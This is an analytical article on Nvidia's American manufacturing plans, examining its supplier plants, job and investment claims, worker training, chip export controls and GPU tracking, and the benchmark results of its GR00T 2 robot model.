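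Making a GPU starts with patterning a silicon wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, now makes Blackwell wafers in volume in Phoenix, Arizona, according to NVIDIA. This is probably the hardest manufacturing step moved to the US so far. But NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that its newer Vera Rubin systems, which use TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre processes, began shipping in volume in the third quarter. Nvidia mentions only Blackwell in connection with Phoenix on its progress page for American manufacturing, so US chip production may be a generation behind.

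A server also needs memory, which Micron makes, and simpler chips that control things like voltage, which Texas Instruments specialises in. Both companies are building or expanding American plants.

The GPU then goes to a packaging plant, which mounts it next to stacks of memory on a shared piece of silicon. Amkor is building such a plant in Peoria, near Phoenix. Until it opens, most of the Phoenix wafers presumably have to go to Asia for this step. Meanwhile, Nvidia is giving the Taiwanese company SPIL billions of dollars to expand packaging in Taiwan by mid-2029.

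Each package sits on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the server's main circuit board. Substrate production is staying in Asia. Kinsus plans to expand its dedicated Nvidia substrate capacity in Taoyuan, Taiwan, more than 3.5-fold. Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes substrates in South Korea, and Ibiden is expanding its Ono plant in Japan. The extra supply from Nvidia's October deals with six suppliers should arrive in 2027 and 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). Even if every American plant on Nvidia's list opens on time, the company's servers will still depend on Asian factories. Chip testing is easier to move, and the Taiwanese testing company KYEC is expanding into the United States.

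Racks exchange much of their data as light from lasers. Coherent is expanding a plant in Sherman, Texas, that makes indium phosphide, the material for these lasers. Lumentum plans to make lasers and other optical devices in Greensboro, North Carolina. Corning is adding plants for fibre connections in North Carolina and Texas.

Wistron puts the finished chips on boards in Fort Worth, and Foxconn assembles racks and joins them into clusters in Houston. Data centers also need power and cooling equipment. SLB, better known for oilfield services, makes some of it in Louisiana, and Crusoe makes switchgear, electrical panels and copper busbars in Oklahoma.

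### Which plants Nvidia pays for

Nvidia agreed in July to prepay Amkor $1.5 billion for packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). A second agreement in October brought the total to nearly $3 billion across Arizona and South Korea. Nvidia is paying in advance for future orders and gets reserved capacity in return.

In May, Nvidia said it would invest up to $3.2 billion in Corning as part of a deal for three new factories, according to NVIDIA's *Building in America, for America*. It also has a $2 billion partnership with Coherent. The federal government also contributed $33 million to the Sherman plant under President Biden and $17 million under President Trump, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs* (2026).

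Suppliers are funding the largest investments on the December list themselves. 自由時報's *輝達攜台積電、鴻海、緯創擴大美國AI製造* (2026) notes that Micron and Texas Instruments announced theirs separately. Both companies sell chips to many other customers and would probably build much of this capacity without Nvidia. Wistron also spent its own money in Fort Worth, but its plant there depends on Nvidia's orders.

Most of the job counts below come from IT之家's *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造* (2026), a detailed account of the December announcement. A dash means Nvidia's announcement, as reported there, included no number.

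| Company and place | Product | Investment | Jobs | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | Chips | – | 6,000 at the first three plants | Operating and expanding |
| Texas Instruments, Texas and Utah | Chips, at seven plants | Over $60 billion | Over 60,000 "supported" | Under construction or planned |
| Micron, Idaho, New York and Virginia | Memory | Over $250 billion, including research | Over 90,000 "supported" | Under construction or planned |
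| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Packaging and testing | Includes $1.5 billion prepaid by Nvidia | Over 3,500 | Under construction |
| Corning, North Carolina and Texas | Optical connections | Includes up to $3.2 billion from Nvidia | Over 3,000 | Under construction or planned |
| Lumentum, Greensboro, North Carolina | Lasers and optical devices | – | Over 400, new and existing | Planned |
| Coherent, Sherman, Texas | Indium phosphide for lasers | $2 billion Nvidia partnership; $50 million in grants | About 550, or 1,000 with construction | Under construction |
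| Wistron, Fort Worth, Texas | Processor boards | $700 million | Over 500 | Operating; second plant due 2027 |
| Foxconn, Houston, Texas | Server trays, racks, DSX POD | – | – | Operating and expanding |
| SLB, Shreveport, Louisiana | Modular infrastructure and cooling | – | Nearly 1,800 | Operating |
| Crusoe, Brighton, Colorado | Modular data centers | – | Over 200 | Planned |
| Crusoe, Tulsa, Oklahoma | Electrical equipment | – | Over 300 | Operating |

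Nvidia also says its partners have manufacturing sites in 43 states, but its map includes sites that companies had only announced by July.

### Adding up the jobs

The plants' numbers add up to about 15,700 jobs, excluding Micron, Texas Instruments and Coherent. Adding the permanent jobs at Coherent, which wasn't on the December list, would bring the total to around 16,250.

Only about 2,600 of the 15,700 jobs clearly exist already, at SLB, Wistron and Crusoe's Tulsa plant. Some of TSMC's 6,000 people must also be at work, since its first plant is running. The rest are mostly forecasts. Nvidia can't take credit for all 15,700, because TSMC's Arizona plants also serve other chip designers and Lumentum's number includes jobs it would preserve rather than create.

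Micron and Texas Instruments together cite over 150,000 jobs, nearly ten times as many as the other plants, but they count jobs "supported", a wider measure that normally includes work at suppliers, in construction and at local businesses where employees spend their wages. Even excluding only construction workers cuts the figure for Coherent's plant from 1,000 to 550. Nvidia's national estimate of more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs comes from a separate calculation, so it isn't a total for these plants.

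### Fort Worth and Houston

Texas is the best place to check Nvidia's promises because some assembly plants there are already shipping products. Wistron opened its Fort Worth factory on 21 July. It was the first in the country to mass-produce the GB300 superchip, a board that combines one Grace CPU with two Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

When the plant opened, it had one production cell for the GB300 and another that would make the Vera Rubin version. The goal was to reach "tens of thousands of boards per month" during 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*, but the December accounts of the plant don't include actual output.

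Hiring is easier to follow. Wistron had 400 to 500 employees in Fort Worth in July and planned to have 1,000 by the end of the year, according to 何 (2026), in *緯創豪擲7億美元德州廠投產輝達GB300，明年資本支出將再擴增*. Nvidia put the number at "over 500" in both July and December. If the December figure was current, Wistron had one month left to double its staff, but Nvidia may have reused the July figure.

CommercialSearch's *Hillwood’s AllianceTexas Lands $760M AI Deal* gives the original plan as two plants with a total of 1.1 million square feet and more than 800 jobs, at an estimated cost of $761 million. The first plant covers 324,000 square feet, and 何 reports that Wistron has already spent nearly $700 million on it. By that account, less than a third of the planned space has used more than 90% of the original budget. But Nvidia calls the $700 million a "combined" investment, so it may have paid for more than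 this building.

The second plant, about twice as large, is due in 2027. It will also assemble complete servers and racks, including for other North American customers. Wistron may build a third if demand stays strong.

Wistron's chairman, Simon Lin, is cautious about how much will move. He says Taiwan remains the company's main base and that all new products will start there. Wistron went to Texas partly to spread its risks, such as possible changes to the trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada. Labour and running costs are higher in Texas, and Wistron faces problems there with parts supply, skilled workers and the infrastructure for liquid cooling.

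Foxconn is harder to assess. It has six plants in Houston, according to 林 (2026), in *台廠伺服器進德州 投資逾70億美元*, but in August Nvidia described a factory for Nvidia systems there as still under construction. Not all of Foxconn's work in Houston is for Nvidia, since its $72 million expansion on Fairbanks North Houston Road is for Apple servers, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026).

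Other Taiwanese manufacturers make the Texas cluster less dependent on these two. Foxconn, Pegatron, Compal, Wistron and Wiwynn have together committed more than $7 billion to the state, according to a count by the research firm TrendForce that 林 cites. Pegatron is already shipping GB200 and GB300 systems. Wiwynn opened a plant near El Paso in September, and Compal plans to begin mass production in early 2027. TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion chip plant in Brazos County, which would add an earlier step of the supply chain to the state.

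State politics could affect demand for the factories' racks. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, wants to pause approvals of new data centers until Texas strengthens protections for local communities. TrendForce sees this as a possible obstacle to AI infrastructure in Texas. The factories could still ship racks to other states, so a pause would hurt them less than it would hurt local data center builders.

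### Robots and the number of workers

Both companies test factory layouts on digital twins, which are detailed computer models, before building them. Wistron also used its model to train workers before the machines arrived. One quality-control simulation now takes 3.6 seconds instead of 15 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Industrial and Manufacturing Sector*. The faster simulation saves engineers' time, but it doesn't show how many people it takes to assemble a board.

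In some Foxconn factories, wheeled humanoid robots pick up and place parts, use two arms together and tighten screws, according to Nvidia. Cameras check whether people follow the correct procedure, and Nvidia says this has helped raise the share of products that pass inspection the first time by 3%. Nvidia has described AI coaches that train new employees in Houston and robots that will assist them, but did not say how many robots or workers there would be.

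Even without humanoid robots, a plant like Fort Worth needs few workers relative to the value of what it helps produce. A GB300 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips and costs about $4 million, according to Huang. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000 boards a month, Fort Worth could supply boards for 833 racks a month, worth $3.3 billion, or $40 billion a year. With 1,000 employees, that is $40 million of finished racks per employee each year. Most of this value comes from chips and other parts made elsewhere, so a huge production target can bring fairly few assembly jobs.

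### How much of the $500 billion exists

On 14 April 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan covered four years, so it should end around April 2029. In July 2026, Nvidia wrote that it had "committed" to the amount. In August, it wrote on its progress page that it "plans" to produce it, and in December it restated the plan with the same $500 billion ceiling.

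The $500 billion is the value of the products, although news reports sometimes make it sound like money for building factories. The promise is for "up to" that amount, so Nvidia could produce far less without breaking it.

Nvidia's progress page lists plants and partners but not the total value produced so far. At $4 million each, $500 billion would buy roughly 125,000 racks. Spreading production evenly over four years would mean making about 2,600 racks a month, or 94,000 superchips, roughly three times the 30,000 boards assumed for Fort Worth.

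At an even pace, Nvidia and its partners would have produced goods worth about $200 billion by December 2026. If the Fort Worth factory had made 30,000 boards a month from August to November, those boards would have gone into racks worth about $13 billion. Pegatron and Foxconn may have added a good deal more, but the total seems unlikely to be close to $200 billion because so much of the planned capacity is new or unfinished.

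That doesn't mean the plan has failed, because factories take time to build and production should rise. But if Nvidia started from zero in December, it would need to average about $17.5 billion a month until April 2029, over five times the value of the racks Fort Worth could supply in this example.

Nvidia has also not said what counts as American production. It could count the full price of a server assembled in Texas with a chip made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan, or only the value added in the United States. The second method would give a much smaller total. A useful progress report would give both totals, along with the number of racks shipped each quarter.

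### Training electricians, students and apprentices

The December training plans mostly cover building and running data centers. Six colleges and universities plan to pilot Nvidia's courses for students and working adults: Alcorn State, Delaware State, Houston City College, Miami Dade College, Miles College and North Carolina A&T. Nvidia says related programmes have already reached nearly 250,000 people in the United States, but "reached" could mean anything from one online lesson to a full course.

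Nvidia is also introducing two certifications for data center workers, which together cover power, cooling, rack installation, dense cabling and troubleshooting. Liquid-cooled racks make these skills more important because a badly fitted connection can leak onto expensive equipment. The certifications' value in the job market will depend on whether employers ask for them.

The largest plan with a first-year target is a pilot with Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which represents electricians in the Washington area. In its first year, the pilot is to train about 6,000 qualified electricians in specialist data center work and introduce about 2,400 apprentices to advanced computing.

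Many of these people already work in the industry. A union spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in May that data centers accounted for at least half of Local 26 members' working hours. The training may make them better at the job or help them move to harder projects, but the 8,400 places shouldn't be counted as new jobs. Local 26 could show the programme's value by publishing how many people finish it and whether their pay or work changes afterwards.

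Apprenticeships are more likely to bring in new workers, because an apprentice earns a wage while learning. Adaptive Construction Solutions, which organises apprenticeships registered with the US Department of Labor, will add Nvidia's courses to its programmes. The two companies agreed in March to train up to 10,000 apprentices, including electricians, pipefitters and welders, according to The Energy Republic's *NVIDIA, Adaptive Construction Solutions Launch 10,000 Apprenticeships for AI & Energy Infrastructure* (2026).

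Little of this addresses the shortage of skilled workers that Wistron described in Fort Worth. A board factory needs people who can run assembly machines and find faults in electronics, while the union pilot and the certifications prepare people to wire and cool data centers. Houston City College could help if its courses include electronics manufacturing, since Foxconn's plants are in the same city.

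## Checking the figures on jobs and growth presented to Washington

Nvidia gave Washington five national economic figures alongside its list of factories. According to Takahashi, Ian Buck said at a press briefing that $600 billion had gone into the AI sector this year and that AI investment accounted for 25% of US economic growth last year. Buck also said that data centers support over 5.5 million jobs, that AI has added a million net new jobs since mid-2023, and that AI data centers provide jobs for more than 300,000 Americans.

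Buck named no sources. In its press release, Nvidia linked the 300,000 figure to a research brief, and the other two job figures closely match published estimates. The investment and growth figures are harder to trace, but they can be roughly checked against public data.

### 300,000 manufacturing jobs

Nvidia (2026) wrote that projected US data center investment in 2026 "could support" more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs. It linked this figure to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), whose title describes AI data centers as a hidden driver of US jobs that risks becoming a missed opportunity.

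Nvidia's original wording describes the jobs that a year of planned spending could support. It was less careful in the summary at the top of the same release, where it wrote that its suppliers are "contributing to over 300,000" such jobs. Buck also spoke of them as jobs that people already have.

A job counts as supported if data center spending pays for it, even if the job existed before. If a factory has 100 workers who make electrical panels for hospitals, and half of its panels now go to data centers instead, data centers support 50 jobs there without having created any.

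Total manufacturing employment has fallen by 300,000 since its post-pandemic peak of 12.9 million in mid-2023, according to the think tank EIG's *The big exceptions to the American manufacturing jobs decline*. This is consistent with the SIEPR figure, since server and electrical equipment makers can hire while other manufacturers cut jobs. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Furman (2026), reports that spending on factory construction has fallen 22% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. Both declines are hard to reconcile with Buck's statement that AI is "reindustrializing America".

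### 5.5 million jobs supported by data centers

This figure matches the total in *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which PwC produced for the industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition. PwC counted 5,495,100 jobs in 2024.

| Jobs | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data center industry itself | 1,004,780 | 1,005,080 | 300 |
| Elsewhere, supported by running data centers | 2,609,390 | 2,778,900 | 169,510 |
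| Elsewhere, supported by building and equipping them | 1,100,110 | 1,711,120 | 611,010 |
| Total | 4,714,280 | 5,495,100 | 780,820 |

The first row covers direct jobs. The other two rows combine indirect jobs, which are at suppliers, with induced jobs, which depend on household spending by direct and indirect employees.

PwC estimated the indirect and induced jobs with a model of what each industry buys from the others. For example, if a data center pays an electrical contractor $1 million, and contractors employ an average of five people per $1 million of sales (an invented number), the model adds five jobs. It then does the same for the contractor's suppliers and for the electricians' household spending. The model does not account for work the electricians would otherwise have done, such as wiring a hospital. PwC warns that its results show activity the industry supports, "not activity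 newly created".

The total also covers far more than AI. PwC included data centers that run ordinary websites and business software, as well as those that companies keep for their own use. It also counted part-time jobs. The total grew by 17% in one year, but direct employment hardly changed. More than three quarters of the growth came from building and equipping data centers, and those jobs will end if the building stops.

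### A million net new jobs

The million-job figure probably comes from an estimate in *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in The Economist in September. The number and the starting date, mid-2023, are the same. But the magazine estimated that AI had created about a million jobs and compared them with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI. If Nvidia used this estimate, the million is a gross figure, and subtracting the layoffs leaves about 800,000.

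Even 800,000 isn't a true net figure, because jobs can also disappear without layoffs. A company that uses AI to answer customers' questions may stop replacing staff who leave. The Economist reports that since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10% in customer service and by about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Young people may also find it harder to get a first job. In a different brief, SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and tentatively attributes part of the rise to AI.

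The Economist's total appears to have two main parts. Five industries involved in building data centers employ about 320,000 more people than they would if they had followed wider trends in construction and manufacturing. Professions close to AI, such as software development and data science, have about 730,000 more jobs than if they had followed the trend for professional work as a whole. The magazine acknowledges that AI didn't create all of these jobs.

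The second comparison has a further weakness, because AI can also affect the trend. Suppose there are 100 engineers and 100 other professionals, and both groups would have grown by 5% without AI. If AI creates no engineering jobs but stops all growth in the other group, there will be 105 engineers and 100 others. Total professional employment will have grown by only 2.5%, so engineers will be 2.5 jobs above trend. The method would attribute those 2.5 jobs to AI, although AI's only effect was to prevent five jobs in the other group.

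Other estimates vary widely. The Economist reports that LinkedIn counts about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster AI adoption, estimates in *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) that AI created 119,900 jobs in 2024, against 12,700 layoffs.

The evidence for a building boom is firmer. The Economist reports that the jobs website Indeed finds data center job vacancies have more than doubled in two years, while job postings overall have fallen. Average hourly pay among electrical contractors rose by nearly 8% in the year to June. Employers in these trades want more workers, but neither figure measures how many of the jobs exist because of AI, since grid upgrades and other factories need electricians too.

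AI has nevertheless been a "modest net drag" on the US labour market, according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt*. The bank's economists compared jobs where AI replaces people with jobs where it helps them, so they presumably missed most of the workers who build data centers. AI could be reducing office employment while data center construction adds jobs elsewhere. Neither Nvidia's figure of a million jobs nor Goldman's finding shows which effect is larger.

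### How long the jobs last

In *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, models a 50-megawatt data center in each state. It estimates that a site in Alabama would support 5,052 jobs during construction and 739 in operation.

The 739 operating jobs in Alabama could still provide more work over time than the 5,052 construction jobs. If construction took two years, the construction jobs would provide about 10,100 years of work, while the operating jobs would provide almost 14,800 over the 20 years of operation that the Chamber assumes. But the construction jobs would be over by the third year, and many of the workers would then have to look for jobs elsewhere, a problem that Salon (2026) also describes.

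Research on individual counties supports the idea that some gains last. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found lasting increases in employment, with the effect on construction strongest at first. House prices and water use also rose, followed by electricity prices. Bahar and Wright (2026) studied about 770 data centers and found that a new one raised private employment in its area by 4–5%. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, are more pessimistic, arguing that the usual quick, secretive deals between developers and local governments bring short-term construction work and revenue but little lasting benefit.

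Adding up local job gains would overstate the national gain. When an electrician moves from Ohio to Virginia to build a data center, employment rises in Virginia and falls in Ohio.

### $600 billion of investment

Nvidia's investment figure of $600 billion is plausible and may even be low. Furman puts US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. That total includes projects abroad and things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Nvidia's figure may exclude those, or it may be an older forecast. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would pay for about 15 gigawatts of AI data centers.

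Much of this money goes to foreign factories. GDP measures what a country produces, and economists usually calculate it from what people spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, $75 million of it on imported servers and $25 million on American builders and materials. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes $75 million of equipment made outside the US, not because importing it makes the country poorer.

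If a factory in Texas assembled the same servers from $65 million of imported parts, GDP would rise by $35 million. American assembly therefore raises GDP only by the value it adds to the parts.

Furman assumes that 75% of the extra data center spending is imported, including nearly 90% of the computers but only about 10% of the construction. The US imported $159 billion of data center equipment from Taiwan in 2025, $142 billion from Mexico and $86 billion from Vietnam, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the pro-tariff Coalition for Prosperous America.

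### A quarter of last year's growth

An industry's contribution sounds much larger as a share of growth than as a share of GDP. If an economy grows by 2%, an industry responsible for a quarter of that growth has added 0.5% to GDP. In a year with only 0.5% growth, the same contribution would account for all of it.

Furman estimates the effect on the level of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he compared actual data center spending with its trend from 2015 to 2022. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. By then, GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage points lower.

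If the economy grew by about 2% last year, Buck's claim of a quarter of growth would amount to 0.5% of GDP, more than Furman finds for the whole period since mid-2024. Imports may explain the difference. Spread over two and a quarter years, the extra spending of 1.3% of GDP comes to just under 0.6% a year, or 29% of 2% growth. Subtracting the 75% that Furman attributes to imports leaves about 0.14% of GDP a year, or 7% of growth. Buck's figure is close to the one without that subtraction, so it may count all the spending, including imported equipment. Buck didn't explain the calculation, so this is only a guess.

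The share can be even larger under a different measure. S&P Global credited data centers and related technology with 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in early 2025. That measure includes spending on imports, and the analysts noted that imports offset the hardware part of the spending in the calculation of GDP.

PwC's study puts the data center industry's total contribution in 2024 at $926.9 billion, or about 3% of GDP, which is ten times Furman's 0.3%. PwC counted everything the existing industry and its suppliers produce. Furman estimated how much smaller the economy would be without the recent surge in building, after allowing for higher interest rates that discourage other investment, such as housing. Furman's approach is better for judging whether the AI boom has made the economy grow.

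Furman's estimate doubles to 0.6% if it includes the rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more. Unemployment is then about 0.3 percentage points lower, or roughly 500,000 fewer unemployed people in a labour force of 170 million. If the building boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. Furman stresses that this is one model. It leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he considers "debatable and not large" so far.

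### What Nvidia wanted on chip exports

The lawmakers who questioned Huang that week were concerned about China's access to Nvidia's chips. Smugglers can take the chips to China, or Chinese companies can keep them in another country and use them over the internet.

The Commerce Department had addressed the second route in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the department's new rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Nvidia said it would apply the rules worldwide and urged Congress to give them a basis in law, which would make the rules harder for a court or a later administration to overturn.

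Nvidia wants customers in the US and allied countries to have "first and best access" to leading American chips. It said Congress and the administration should decide which chips companies can export to "countries of concern" and in what quantities, and should adjust the limits as technology advances. Nvidia therefore accepts export limits, but its position could allow some sales to China, and more of them as today's best chips become outdated.

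Apart from Huang's denials, Nvidia responded to the smuggling allegations mainly with new controls, which it announced on 30 November, just before he faced Congress. The company is hiring a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security, all reporting to the CEO (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). The compliance chief will also report to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*), which matters because Huang's own relationship with a former executive of a suspected smuggler brought on much of the scrutiny.

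The main technical measure is Fleet Intelligence, free Nvidia software that monitors GPUs and checks their identity cryptographically. Nvidia will require it at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US. Nvidia had already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

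The software estimates a GPU's location partly from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a GPU within 5 milliseconds, the GPU can be at most 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the network may just be busy.

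This check can't detect remote use. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, the GPU is still where it should be, so Nvidia would need to know who the cloud company's customers are to detect the rental. The software also can't locate a GPU that never connects to it. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which could reveal missing machines.

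Fleet Intelligence's coverage is still limited. It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about the number in 1,400 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. Takahashi reports that Foxconn's Houston campus is to build nearly 500 of these racks a month, so that site alone would produce as many GPUs in less than three months.

The new rules will also burden honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supports measures against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region", and would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get licences.

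Nvidia's job and growth figures don't help Congress much with these decisions, because they are about spending on data centers in the United States, which doesn't depend on selling chips to China. Lawmakers would learn more from how many GPUs have failed a location check and how many of those Nvidia later found.

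## Judging the robot and wireless-sensing results

Nvidia's robotics figures are easier to check than its job figures because they come from counting what robots did rather than from economic models. The best-known figures come from a test in which a robot assembled three toys. With a reasoning agent supervising it, the robot succeeded in at least 97 of 100 attempts at each toy, compared with 71 to 84 without the agent.

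### How a robot learns a task

If a server factory wants a robot to plug in memory modules, the developers first need examples of the work. The most useful ones come from people steering the robot by remote control, because each recording contains the movement commands as well as the camera images. But every hour of recording ties up a robot and an operator. Recording people doing the job with a hand-held gripper is cheaper, and filming them using their own hands is cheaper still.

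Nvidia used all three methods for GR00T 2, the open robot model it introduced on 9 November. The training data included 402,730 hours (about 46 years) of video filmed from the worker's viewpoint, 10,184 hours with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remote control, according to *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает* (Antipov, 2026).

The robot can then practise in simulation, where dropping a module does no damage. Nvidia's Isaac Lab software trains thousands of simulated robots at once and rewards successful attempts. Its latest version can use Newton, a physics engine that models how cables and cloth bend. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that, in one test of hand skills, this combination trained up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version with an older engine. A skill can still fail on the real robot if the simulated friction or lighting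 was wrong, so the developers must also test it there.

The finished model usually runs on a computer inside the robot, such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, because a robot can't wait for a distant data center to respond when an object slips from its fingers. Nvidia made a smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of the model for this, called GR00T 2 Turbo. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, it takes 124 milliseconds to make each prediction, so it makes about eight a second. A faster control program moves the joints between predictions.

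### What a world action model predicts

Many earlier robot models take a camera image and an instruction and predict the next movement directly. GR00T 2 is a world action model, which NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* defines as one that learns how the world is likely to change and which actions can shape that change. As the robot pushes in a memory module, GR00T 2 predicts the arm's next movements and the camera images that should follow, including what happens when the module touches the slot.

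This makes ordinary video useful for training. A film of a person plugging in a module shows what happens to the module, even though it contains no commands for a robot's motors. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that the model's average progress on 72 real tasks rose from 50% to 70% when Nvidia increased the amount of human video. Progress can include partly finished tasks, so this doesn't mean the robot completed 70% of them.

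GR00T 2 can also transfer skills between bodies. A robot with two five-fingered hands learned a small laboratory task from human demonstrations alone. It had to place filter paper in a funnel and wet it, and it succeeded 65% of the time. A robot still needs some general movement data of its own before it can learn skills this way.

### The toy test

*从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (机器最前线, 2026) reports that the robot in the toy test was a YAM arm, which had to assemble the toys one after another. In the supervised runs, a reasoning agent divided the job into steps, directed GR00T 2 to perform them and checked the results. If a part fell, the agent could use other tools to deal with the problem and then continue. In 100 attempts at each toy, the robot assembled the plane 98 times and the tractor and car 97 times each.

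A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why checking helps so much. Suppose a toy takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. The robot then finishes 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the toys. If the agent notices every failure and the robot can retry each failed step once, a step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the robot finishes 98.8% of the toys. This gain is similar to the one Nvidia measured, and it doesn't require GR00T 2 to get better at any single movement.

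One hundred attempts is a respectable number for a robotics test. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For a success rate p in n attempts, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Attempts | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
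| 10 | 10 | 72–100% |
| 100 | 84 | 76–90% |
| 100 | 97 | 92–99% |
| 1,000 | 970 | 96–98% |

With ten attempts per toy, even a perfect score could have been luck, because its interval overlaps widely with the interval for eight successes. With 100 attempts, the intervals for the best result without the agent and the worst result with it no longer overlap, so the agent's benefit in this test is very unlikely to be due to chance.

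The interval only accounts for chance variation under the same conditions, not for a different table, worn parts or a toy the developers never tried. Other GR00T 2 results show how much the set-up matters. A pair of Sharpa robot hands assembled a toy truck 65% of the time, and a robot that had learned from hand-held gripper demonstrations succeeded with a toy dump truck 60% of the time.

A 97% success rate may also be too low for a factory. At 500 assemblies a shift, it means 15 failures, and someone has to clear up each one. The factory would need to know how long an assembly takes as well, since recovering from mistakes takes the robot time.

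### How Nvidia chose the 50 tasks

Nvidia has also promoted a test of how fast GR00T 2 learns. Across 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, it succeeded 40% of the time on average with no demonstration, 71% with one and 95% with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes, and the extra training took half an hour on one RTX 5090 graphics card. Docca writes that, with no demonstration, the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. This share is higher than the 40% average success rate because it counts a task as completed even if most attempts failed.

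The 95% average needs more caution. 机器最前线 reports that, according to Nvidia's white paper, the company picked the tasks from those where the model reached at least 80% after five demonstrations. A low score was therefore impossible, and the average doesn't show how often five demonstrations would be enough for tasks a factory chose.

After five demonstrations, the robot succeeded on every attempt in 37 of the 50 tasks. For the average to be 95%, the other 13 must have averaged about 81%, just above the cut-off. A company could learn more by picking ten of its own tasks before anyone has tried them on the robot, and counting the results of all ten.

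Nvidia planned to release the model's weights and code in December, which would let outside laboratories repeat these tests. General-purpose models are also starting to compete with specialised robot models. In a simulated test that Nvidia published in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks, more than several of the specialised models. But it took 18.56 seconds per decision, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo, so for now such a model is more useful as the supervising agent than for moving the fingers.

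### What the IGX Thor certificate covers

None of these success rates shows that a robot is safe to work beside. On safety, Nvidia points to IGX Thor, its computer for industrial and medical machines. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified that the chip conforms to IEC 61508, according to 中金在线.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people, and it covers two causes of failure. Parts can fail at random, for example when a memory cell changes its value, so the manufacturer has to estimate how often this happens and show that the chip detects enough of these faults. Engineers can also make design mistakes, so the manufacturer has to show that it specified, reviewed and tested the chip in a controlled way.

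The standard has four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average. The limit applies to the whole function, which for "stop the arm if a person comes within a metre" includes the camera, the computer, its software and the brakes.

Suppose the camera fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, the computer 0.1 times and the brakes 0.8 times. Each part is below the limit, but their combined rate of 1.2 exceeds it. With a certified chip, the robot's manufacturer doesn't have to prove the chip's share of that rate, but it still has to prove the rest. It should also check which level the certificate covers and under what conditions.

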